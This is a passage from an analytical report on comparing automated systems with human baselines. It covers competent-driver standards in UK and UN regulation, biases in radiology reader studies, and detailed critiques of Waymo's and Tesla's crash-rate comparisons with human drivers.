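Britain's law commissions had earlier considered two other standards: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Some people who responded to the government wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. The government declined, partly because early British fleets will be too small for anyone to tell whether they have met such a target. Assessors will instead look mostly at behaviour, such as how a vehicle anticipates hazards.

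None of this is binding yet, because Section 2 was not in force in August 2026 and both Houses of Parliament have to approve the final principles. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The UK government plans the detailed regulations for the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

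The United Nations rules for automated driving use nearly the same words. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved them in June 2026 and that they require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. They were expected to take effect in about a month, according to the article, but the treaty procedure is slower. A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, lists Regulation 185 as a draft and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. A parallel rule, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), is for countries outside that treaty, such as the US.

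Regulation 185 leaves manufacturers a lot of freedom in how they define the competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that treats this driver as a "general concept". A manufacturer may use a simulated driver, a list of good behaviours or both, as long as it explains its choice. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same legal standard using quite different versions of this driver.

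An older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping, contains two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver, and they set different standards. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which one car had cut in front of another. The first model reacts 1.15 seconds after it perceives the cut-in, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 38 cases and crashed in three of those. The second model braked earlier than the real driver in 28 cases and never crashed, and the researchers consider it overly careful.

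Near-crashes are by definition cases in which the human driver avoided a collision, so a model could only equal the real drivers' crash record or, as with the three crashes here, do worse. But the late braking is a more general problem, because an automated car that matched the first model could meet the benchmark while reacting more slowly than ordinary attentive drivers.

### Radiologists in a test

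Radiologists in a reader study know they are being tested. No patient is waiting, a missed cancer harms nobody, and they may expect far more disease than usual. The laboratory effect is the resulting difference between how they perform in a test and at work.

In 2008, David Gur and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh compared nine radiologists' readings of mammograms in the clinic with their later readings of the same mammograms in a laboratory. On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. One experiment can't establish how large the effect is elsewhere, or even that it always goes in this direction. But it does mean that software can beat radiologists in a laboratory test without being better than the same radiologists at work.

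Tests often withhold information too, as the PANORAMA study did with patients' histories and earlier scans. Earlier scans can be decisive, because a shadow unchanged for three years is usually harmless, but the same shadow is alarming if last year's scan was clear. Removing them puts doctors at a disadvantage but doesn't affect software that reads one scan at a time. Such a test fairly compares what each can get from a single scan, but it is a poor guide to which would do better in a hospital.

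A group of readers may also mix experts with novices. Suppose six specialists each catch 88% of cancers and four trainees each catch 70%. Their average is about 81%, so software that catches 84% "outperforms radiologists" even though it misses more cancers than any of the specialists. The average is the right comparator for a hospital where that mixture of people reads the scans, but not for one where specialists read them all. A study can serve both hospitals by reporting scores separately for each level of experience.

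### How researchers report human baselines

AI research more generally has the same problems. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on measurement theory and AI testing, and used it to draw up a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They applied the checklist to 115 baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. They conclude that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often use such baselines to call a model "super-human".

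*HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of these, one stated how much time the people had, and one stated the resolution of their screens. A person with ten seconds and a phone will do worse on many images than one with ten minutes and a large monitor, but readers of nearly all these reports can't tell which conditions the people worked under.

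*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, illustrates what adequate documentation of a human baseline would include. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. If there was no human baseline, developers should explain why.

These questions apply equally well to robots and medical software. But the gallbladder robot was compared with only one surgeon, so even perfect documentation would not show how it compares with surgeons in general.

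### How the choice of cases changes the result

Test sets enriched with cancer cases make false alarms look like a smaller problem than they are. In a test of 1,000 scans, half of them with cancer, software with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 400 cancers and 50 healthy people, so 89% of its alarms are right. In screening, where perhaps six women in 1,000 have cancer, the same software flags about five cancers and 99 healthy women, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are right. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings here, but in practice they may also differ, because researchers assembling a test set can choose unusually obvious tumours or unusually healthy patients.

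Researchers also exclude cases that are hard to analyse, often for good reasons. Olleja and colleagues describe how 685 recorded events became the 38 in their study. An earlier team had the resources to review only the first 209, and kept 51. It dropped events on roads with more than a slight curve, events with poor video and events in which the driver had steered instead of braking. The remaining 38 are suitable for testing models that can only brake, but not for comparing those models with people on a bend or when the best response is to swerve.

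The equivalent in radiology is discarding blurred scans. If the software can't read 5% of scans and the researchers leave them out, its score covers only the other 95%. A radiologist still has to deal with the excluded scans, perhaps by calling the patient back for another one.

A restricted operating domain selects cases in a similar way. In 2022 Waymo's taxi service did not use freeways, and Kusano and colleagues note that it excluded parking lots. A national human average includes freeway driving, which has fewer crashes per mile than driving on city streets, so it can make a city robotaxi look worse than it is. Conversely, a robotaxi that stays off the road in heavy snow will look better than it is if the human rate includes snowy days. The solution is to match the human rate to the same streets and conditions, as Waymo's benchmarks attempt to do.

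The machine may also hand hard cases back to people. A scan-reading program can refer uncertain images to a person, and some automated cars prompt a person to take over. The British draft principles do not cover the safety of that handover, which the government has left to other regulations. When a machine hands over cases, people's results depend partly on the machine, and a study that scores only the cases it kept will miss this effect.

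### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, 200 of which show cancer. New software reads the 8,000 easier scans by itself and leaves the 2,000 harder ones to the radiologists. Each group contains 100 cancers, and we assume the number of false alarms stays the same.

Before the change, radiologists spent two minutes on each easy scan and six on each hard one, or 28,000 minutes in all. The software now handles the easy scans, which are 80% of the total, so the hospital cuts the radiologists' reading time by 80%, to 5,600 minutes. But the hard scans alone used to take 12,000 minutes. The radiologists now have 2.8 minutes for each hard scan instead of six, and they miss more cancers.

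| Scans | Cancers present | Found before, by radiologists | Found after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 easier scans | 100 | 90 | 93, by the software |
| 2,000 harder scans | 100 | 70 | 60, by radiologists |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 153 (76.5%) |

The software is better than the radiologists on the scans it accepts, finding 93 cancers to their 90. But the hospital now misses 47 cancers a year instead of 40. Comparing the software's 93% on these easy scans with the radiologists' earlier 80% on all scans would misleadingly increase its lead from 3 points to 13.

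If the hospital had kept all 12,000 minutes for the hard scans and the radiologists had still found 70 of the 100 cancers in them, the total would have risen to 163, with 16,000 minutes saved, so the software isn't at fault. The service improves as long as the radiologists find at least 68 of those 100. The hospital can't learn whether they will from a study of the software alone, so it has to count the missed cancers among all 10,000 patients.

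## Do Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers?

Waymo compares the crash rate of its driverless cars with that of the average human driver in the same areas. This requires counts of crashes and miles for both groups, and each count depends on choices about what to include. Waymo reports a much lower crash rate for its cars. An independent study also finds a large reduction overall, but a much smaller one in San Francisco.

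### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo describes its method in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it:

1. Waymo's crashes come from the reports it must file under the Standing General Order. It keeps those that happened with no human driver in the car, and drops those in which its car was parked or touched nothing. Police records don't count such vehicles for human drivers either.
2. Waymo sorts the crashes by outcome, such as a reported injury to anyone involved, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. For serious injuries it requests the police report and uses the severity that the police recorded.
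3. The human figures come from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the same counties. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.
4. The unit is a vehicle in a crash. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.
5. Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. The city's average is 3. For a robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.
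6. Waymo applies the 32% correction for unreported injury crashes by dividing the human injury rate by 0.68, which increases it by almost half.

Waymo introduced the weighting in January 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). In the same release, it widened the definition of an injury crash to include injuries of unknown severity mentioned only in the case materials, which could only raise Waymo's count.

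### From 7 million miles to 271 million

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. But Waymo's rate is based on only about three crashes.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles, enough to show statistically significant reductions in airbag-deployment and serious-injury crashes too. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

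By June 2026, Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million miles. It had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Over the full distance, that is about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. The last column of the table shows each reduction without the correction for unreported crashes.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without the 32% correction |
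|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 74% |

These were still the latest figures in late November 2026. Waymo released its September 2025 data in mid-December 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025), so the next release is probably only weeks away.

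The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death is based on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%. Dividing 55 by 0.948 gives 58 expected crashes for human drivers, which leaves 3 for Waymo. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report before publication. If the true number were six, the reduction would be 90%.

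Waymo's advantage varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, 48% fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had. These rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How much depends on the benchmark

The correction for unreported crashes is the most doubtful number in the injury comparison. Removing it is a harsh test, because Waymo's nearly complete reports are then compared with only the human crashes reported to police. Without the correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the overall reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The reduction is smallest in Los Angeles, where it falls to 49%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't use the correction, and Waymo had 82% fewer airbag crashes.

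San Francisco also strongly affects the total. It accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because its human crash rate is so high. In the other four areas combined, the reduction is 73%, or 60% without the correction.

The weighting by location is harder to check, but Kusano and colleagues (2023) report older human rates without the weighting or the correction: 1.24 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 3.98 in San Francisco and 1.54 in Los Angeles. Waymo's current injury crash rate in the three cities is still about 70% lower than those rates. Waymo's choices therefore enlarge the reduction, but no reasonable alternative comes close to eliminating it.

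### The Insurance Institute's study

The study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, published in July 2026, is the best independent check so far. The researchers tried to identify which robotaxi crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and compared only those with police records of human crashes. They didn't use Waymo's benchmarks or its correction for unreported crashes.

The researchers started with 1,692 records filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, both filed a report on every Cruise crash. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two with incomplete descriptions, which left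 736.

For each of the 736 incidents, the researchers read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no costly sensors or famous brand. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually didn't count a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any cases left unresolved. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups.

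Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the final comparison covers Waymo alone. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
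|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result means very little. Two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with any true rate from 0.4 to 13 per million.

The study also helps explain Waymo's weaker record in front-to-rear crashes. In two-vehicle crashes of this type, the Waymo was hit from behind 13 times and hit the car ahead twice. Waymos ran into other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymos 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

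The main weakness is that the researchers had to judge which incidents people would report. They excluded 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor. Counting all of them would raise Waymo's rate to 7.4 per million, almost twice the human rate. That comparison would be absurd, because the 308 include many trivial contacts, but it shows how much the result depends on the researchers' judgement. Waymo would be no better than human drivers if they had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308.

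Teoh and colleagues tested their judgement by checking which company reports mentioned police involvement. The reports mentioned it in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rejected cases. The researchers take this as a sign that their method overstates the number of robotaxi crashes reported to police, but the percentages suggest a slight understatement. Because they rejected so many incidents, the percentages imply about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless incidents, about 83 involved the police, and the reduction is 59% instead of 68%.

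### Why San Francisco looks so different

In San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues finds 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures differ partly because Waymo's covers only injury crashes. When Teoh and colleagues count only those, they find a 76% reduction.

The second reason is that the human benchmark covers a larger area than Waymo's driverless cars did. During the study period, the cars stayed roughly within San Francisco. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, because it is simple to define and has mileage data. Human crash rates across that whole area are much lower than in the city. The county rates in Kusano and colleagues' 2023 paper, which come from 2022 police records without any correction, can be used to redo the IIHS comparison with a closer match.

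| Crashes counted | Waymo rate in the IIHS study | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable, wider urban area | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
| Injury only, wider urban area | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| All police-reportable, San Francisco County | 1.56 | 5.86 | 73% |
| Injury only, San Francisco County | 0.31 | 3.98 | 92% |

The independent count, measured against the county benchmark, gives nearly the same reduction in injury crashes as Waymo's own count. The check is rough because Waymo had only five injury crashes in the IIHS data for the city and the human rates cover a single year. But the city is clearly a better match than the region for cars that rarely left the city.

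Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests another explanation, which is that "police-reportable" may not mean the same thing everywhere. The county figures give this some support. Injury crashes make up 68% of the human crash rate in San Francisco, but only 29% in Phoenix. The real shares are unlikely to differ that much, so many minor collisions in San Francisco probably never reach police records. Their absence makes human drivers look better in a count of all crashes but has much less effect on a count of injuries.

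### Empty cars and slow streets

Six months before the IIHS study, the journalist David Zipper argued that the question was still open. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes several researchers who were not convinced by Waymo's data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied point by point. (Its author discloses being married to an employee of Google, which has the same parent company as Waymo.)

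Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University and one of Zipper's sources, points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers. A robotaxi that carries one passenger half the time has 0.5 occupants on average, while a human-driven taxi with the same passengers has 1.5. Koopman would therefore expect a robotaxi to cause a third as much harm to its occupants even if it crashed just as often.

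The IIHS data show that this effect is real. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Of those, 19% caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the crashes with people on board. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. Raising Waymo's current injury rate by the same proportion would cut its advantage from 82% to about 75%.

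Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags are also down 82%. It also counts injuries to people outside the car, and reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Cars driving without passengers can't explain either result. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to crashes is arguably a benefit in itself, unless robotaxis also add traffic.

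Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, considers it unfair to compare Waymo's cars with human driving in general, because they have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. That would be a good objection to a national benchmark, but both Waymo and IIHS exclude freeways and use local rates. The Argument notes that a national figure would make Waymo look worse.

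The human benchmark still doesn't fully match where and when Waymo's cars drive. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may choose slower streets within the same neighbourhoods, but nobody has data on human mileage by speed limit to adjust for this. The hours of driving may also differ, and Waymo can't adjust for them because its human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison would be biased against Waymo if its cars do more night driving than people do. None of these results applies to freeways.

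### Remote helpers and software updates

When a Waymo car cannot determine how to proceed, it can contact a person in a remote centre. Waymo says these people supply information about the situation, while Zipper says they occasionally take the controls. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics centre, argues that a safety claim is incomplete without details of this "human babysitting". Waymo cites an audit by the German firm TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's programme followed industry standards.

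Remote help doesn't make the crash figures less relevant to passengers or pedestrians, because it is part of Waymo's service. But the figures describe cars with helpers available, so they can't show how the software would perform alone. They also might not hold if the fleet grows faster than the number of helpers, or if many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked intersections. Cummings suggested that the remote operation may have contributed. An audit of good practice doesn't give the public the number of helpers per car.

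Software updates create a similar problem, since Waymo pools crashes from every version it has used without a driver. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad one could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part for a reliable comparison, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. The fleet had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, so more than half of the 271 million did come in the nine months after that.

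The argument about small samples is also getting weaker as the fleet grows. The cars drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, judging from the earlier total of 220 million in Waymo (2026). At current rates, they would have about 34 injury crashes over that distance, compared with nearly 190 for human drivers. Waymo could therefore publish a quarterly injury rate that would reveal a serious decline in safety. That rate would still come too late to stop a faulty update, which would have to be caught by testing before release.

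### Too few deaths to judge

Zipper also compares deaths. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one every 64 million miles. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this simple division would give Waymo a higher death rate than average drivers.

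The Argument objects that the two figures have different units. The human figure is all miles divided by all deaths, while the Waymo figure is based on the number of fatal crashes involving a Waymo. Most fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so counting this way makes any group of drivers look worse. By The Argument's calculation, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles. That rate would give 2.3 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two.

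Koopman instead divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths. Both methods suggest that Waymo did no worse than human drivers, but neither shows that it did better. Waymo had two crashes where 2.3 were expected, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 90% reduction in the crash rate to a tripling.

The details of the crashes are more informative than the division. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) recounts that in San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in a line of cars when a Tesla hit the line at 98 mph. A person in another car died, and that car bumped the Waymo. In the second crash, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different vehicle then hit and killed the rider. Both crashes seem to meet Waymo's definition of a serious-injury crash, so they are presumably two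 of the three in its count.

Such small numbers can easily mislead. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College in New York argued in a report that Waymo's taxis cause more fatal crashes and injuries per mile than the city's other for-hire vehicles. According to Miller, the crash with the speeding Tesla made up a third of the statistical case. The researchers have since retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note to Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*.

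Koopman estimates that comparing deaths clearly will take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it doesn't have enough yet. Zipper was therefore right that the question of deaths was open, and it still is. He also concluded that nobody knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash. That was already wrong in January 2026 for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets, but it is still fair for other companies' robotaxis.

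### Failures without a collision, and extra traffic

Crash rates leave out some dangerous behaviour. In December 2025 Waymo issued a voluntary recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. This causes no crash if no child is in the way. In early March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Such a delay could kill a patient but would not be counted as a crash.

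Waymo does count crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its cars after it has stopped in the road, but this covers only part of the problem. The Argument suggests comparing how often the cars make unusual mistakes with how often they avoid ordinary human ones. The crash rate gives this comparison for collisions, but neither Zipper nor The Argument reports how often robotaxis or people block ambulances or pass school buses. Low crash rates therefore don't justify ignoring these failures, and a few alarming cases don't show that robotaxis are worse than human drivers.

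Zipper also warns that robotaxis could increase total driving, and therefore crashes. Waymo replies that, with a reduction of more than 80%, it would have to increase overall mileage by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This is a mistake, because the effect depends on what the new trips replace. If a robotaxi replaces a human driver, it can drive more than five miles for every mile replaced before injury crashes increase. But if it replaces a train journey or a walk, every mile adds crash risk, at a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Crash rates per mile don't show which kind of trip will increase more in a city.

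### What the Standing General Order leaves out

The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so the federal data alone can't show how often their vehicles crash per mile. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but its crash rate per mile fell. The federal data would show only the increase. Teoh and colleagues judged 10 crashes involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, to be police-reportable, but could not say whether that number was high or low.

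Even Waymo's mileage figure comes from the company itself. An ordinary error in it would not change the conclusion, because Waymo's injury rate would match the human benchmark only if it had driven less than a fifth of the miles it claims. Regulators still shouldn't have to depend on a company's willingness to publish its mileage.

The order has other gaps that make the records hard to use:

- A single crash can appear in several records, with nothing to mark the most complete one.
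- Companies must report a crash if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, but no field shows who or what was driving at the moment of impact.
- The records don't distinguish a remote worker who gives advice from one who operates the controls.
- Injury severity uses a different scale from the one in police records, and only the worst injury in each crash appears.
- Companies can black out parts of the written description, and sometimes all of it.

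In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage to roughly the level at which drivers must call the police. This should remove many of the trivial contacts that the IIHS researchers had to read through. A drop in reported crashes after that date may therefore reflect the new rule instead of safer driving. The records will still be more complete than those for human drivers.

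Teoh and colleagues think their method of reading every description is unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's announcement of the study that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

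## Is Tesla's driving software safer than a human driver?

Claims that Tesla's driving software crashes less often than human drivers, or more often, are not well supported. Tesla advertises a better crash record than human drivers for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that can drive on most roads while the driver watches. However, a human driver was supervising on all of those miles. Several news outlets have claimed that the cars in Tesla's small robotaxi fleet crash four times as often as human drivers.

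### How Tesla gets its numbers

Reuters (2026) traced the claims in an investigation published in May. Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's chief financial officer, told investors in July 2025 that a car on FSD was "10x safer". Board chair Robyn Denholm repeated the figure at a shareholder meeting in November, where chief executive Elon Musk showed a chart claiming "85% less crashes". Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page expresses this as "7x fewer major and minor collisions", next to a warning that the driver must supervise. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, puts Tesla's claim at nine times fewer major collisions by November 2026. (Motorhead is a newsletter critical of Tesla.)

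The current method dates from November 2025, a few weeks after Waymo's co-chief executive had urged companies to publish more data, according to O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. It works like this:

1. When an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, the car reports it automatically, and Tesla counts a major collision.
2. The collision counts as an FSD collision if FSD was on at any point in the last five seconds before impact.
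3. For the human figure, Tesla divides all the miles driven in the US by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes after which at least one car needed a tow truck.

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives collision counts for February 2026. Teslas had 830 major collisions in 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, and about 16,000 in 35 billion miles of manual driving with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

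| Group | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Teslas with FSD on and a driver supervising | 5.3 million |

By Tesla's figures, Teslas with FSD on go eight times as far between major collisions as the average American car, but most of that gap is unrelated to FSD. Teslas with FSD off already go 3.3 times as far as the average car, and Teslas with FSD on go 2.4 times as far as those with it off.

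The estimate for human drivers has also changed. In November 2025 it was 698,781 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), and FSD's advantage was a factor of 7.2. About half of the rise from 7.2 to 8 came from lowering the estimate for human drivers.

### Airbags, tow trucks and old cars

The most serious fault Reuters found is that Tesla defines a crash more broadly for human drivers than for FSD. Suppose two cars collide, no airbag fires and a tow truck takes one of them away. Tesla adds two vehicles to the human count if humans were driving both cars, but adds nothing to the FSD count if one of them was a Tesla on FSD.

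Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison. Tesla's claimed safety advantage fell from a factor of ten to about three. Two other researchers checked the result. He analyzed the older claim, which combined FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler highway system. If the mismatch in crash types inflates the current claim as much, the factor of eight falls to about 2.7, and a manually driven Tesla is barely safer than the average car.

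Tesla says it chose the tow-away database because it comes closest to the company's own definition of a major collision. A broader federal database consists mostly of crashes with only property damage. That is a good reason to use the tow-away database, but it doesn't justify counting every vehicle in it. The database also records which crashes set off airbags, so the count could be limited to those.

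Reuters' second objection is that Teslas are newer, at 4.1 years old on average compared with 12.8 for American vehicles. Newer cars from almost every maker have features that prevent crashes. Phil Koopman, the engineering professor who also questioned Waymo's figures, likened the comparison to boasting that "my jet airplane is faster than your World War II bomber". Age probably matters less than the tow-truck issue, though. In the insurance data used to assess Waymo, drivers of newer cars had only about a fifth fewer claims than drivers in general.

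### Five seconds, lost data and easier roads

Koopman adds several more objections in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took up some of them in a letter to NHTSA, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published in June.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds before impact. If a driver takes over from FSD in a dangerous situation and crashes seven seconds later, Tesla counts a manual collision, which lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the rate for manual driving. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take control, but Koopman replies that a surprised driver can need much longer. Thirty seconds is too long for some crashes, since a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in that time and may crash for reasons unrelated to FSD. Tesla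 could settle the matter by publishing crash counts under both rules.

A violent crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it received no data. This biases the comparison with the US average, because police records include these crashes. The bias matters less when Tesla compares its own cars with each other, since manually driven Teslas lose data in the same way.

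The mix of roads differs too. The old factor of ten was raised by Autopilot's highway miles, where crashes are rarer. Tesla dropped Autopilot from the figures in November 2025, but highways make up 63% of FSD miles and only 46% of manual miles. In Tesla's data, manual driving has about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, so the difference in roads alone would make FSD look as if it had about 16% fewer major collisions per mile.

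### Teslas compared with Teslas

Tesla calls the comparison between FSD and manual driving in its own cars the "most direct and statistically valid". It is the better comparison, because the cars are similar and have the same sensors, and a crash is defined the same way for both. The newest North American figures are one major collision per 5.5 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million without, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese report from July. The distance between major collisions is therefore 2.5 times as long with FSD, far below the seven or nine times in the advertising.

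Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, compares the company's driving software with human drivers on each type of road. EVwire reports the reduction on highways.

| Road type, North America, 2025 | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Fewer major collisions with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 45% |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 69% |
| Urban collectors | 22% | 33% | 50% |
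| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 40% |

Luck can't explain reductions of this size over almost 2 billion miles. The European figures are less certain. Tesla reported in September 2026 that FSD was 4.1 times less likely to crash in Europe, based on 102 million kilometres of driving. Benzinga's *Tesla Touts Full Self-Driving as 4.1X Less Likely to Crash* (2026) gives the counts as 12 collisions with FSD and, over a much greater distance, 627 without it. A count of 12 has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 21, so the factor could be anywhere from 2.3 to 8. The reported factor was 5.2 in July, based on 65 million kilometres.

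### The driver chooses the miles

Even the figures by road type don't show that FSD prevents crashes, because drivers decide when to use it. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39* that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. It describes the results there as "observational associations" and not as estimates of what FSD causes, but its advertising omits this caveat.

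FSD could look much safer than manual driving just because drivers use it more in easy conditions. Suppose a fleet drives a million easy miles and a million hard miles in rain and heavy traffic. With either FSD or manual driving, there is an average of one crash per million easy miles and four per million hard miles. If drivers use FSD for 80% of the easy miles and 20% of the hard ones, the million FSD miles produce an average of 1.6 crashes and the million manual miles produce 3.4. FSD then looks more than twice as safe, even though it prevented no crashes.

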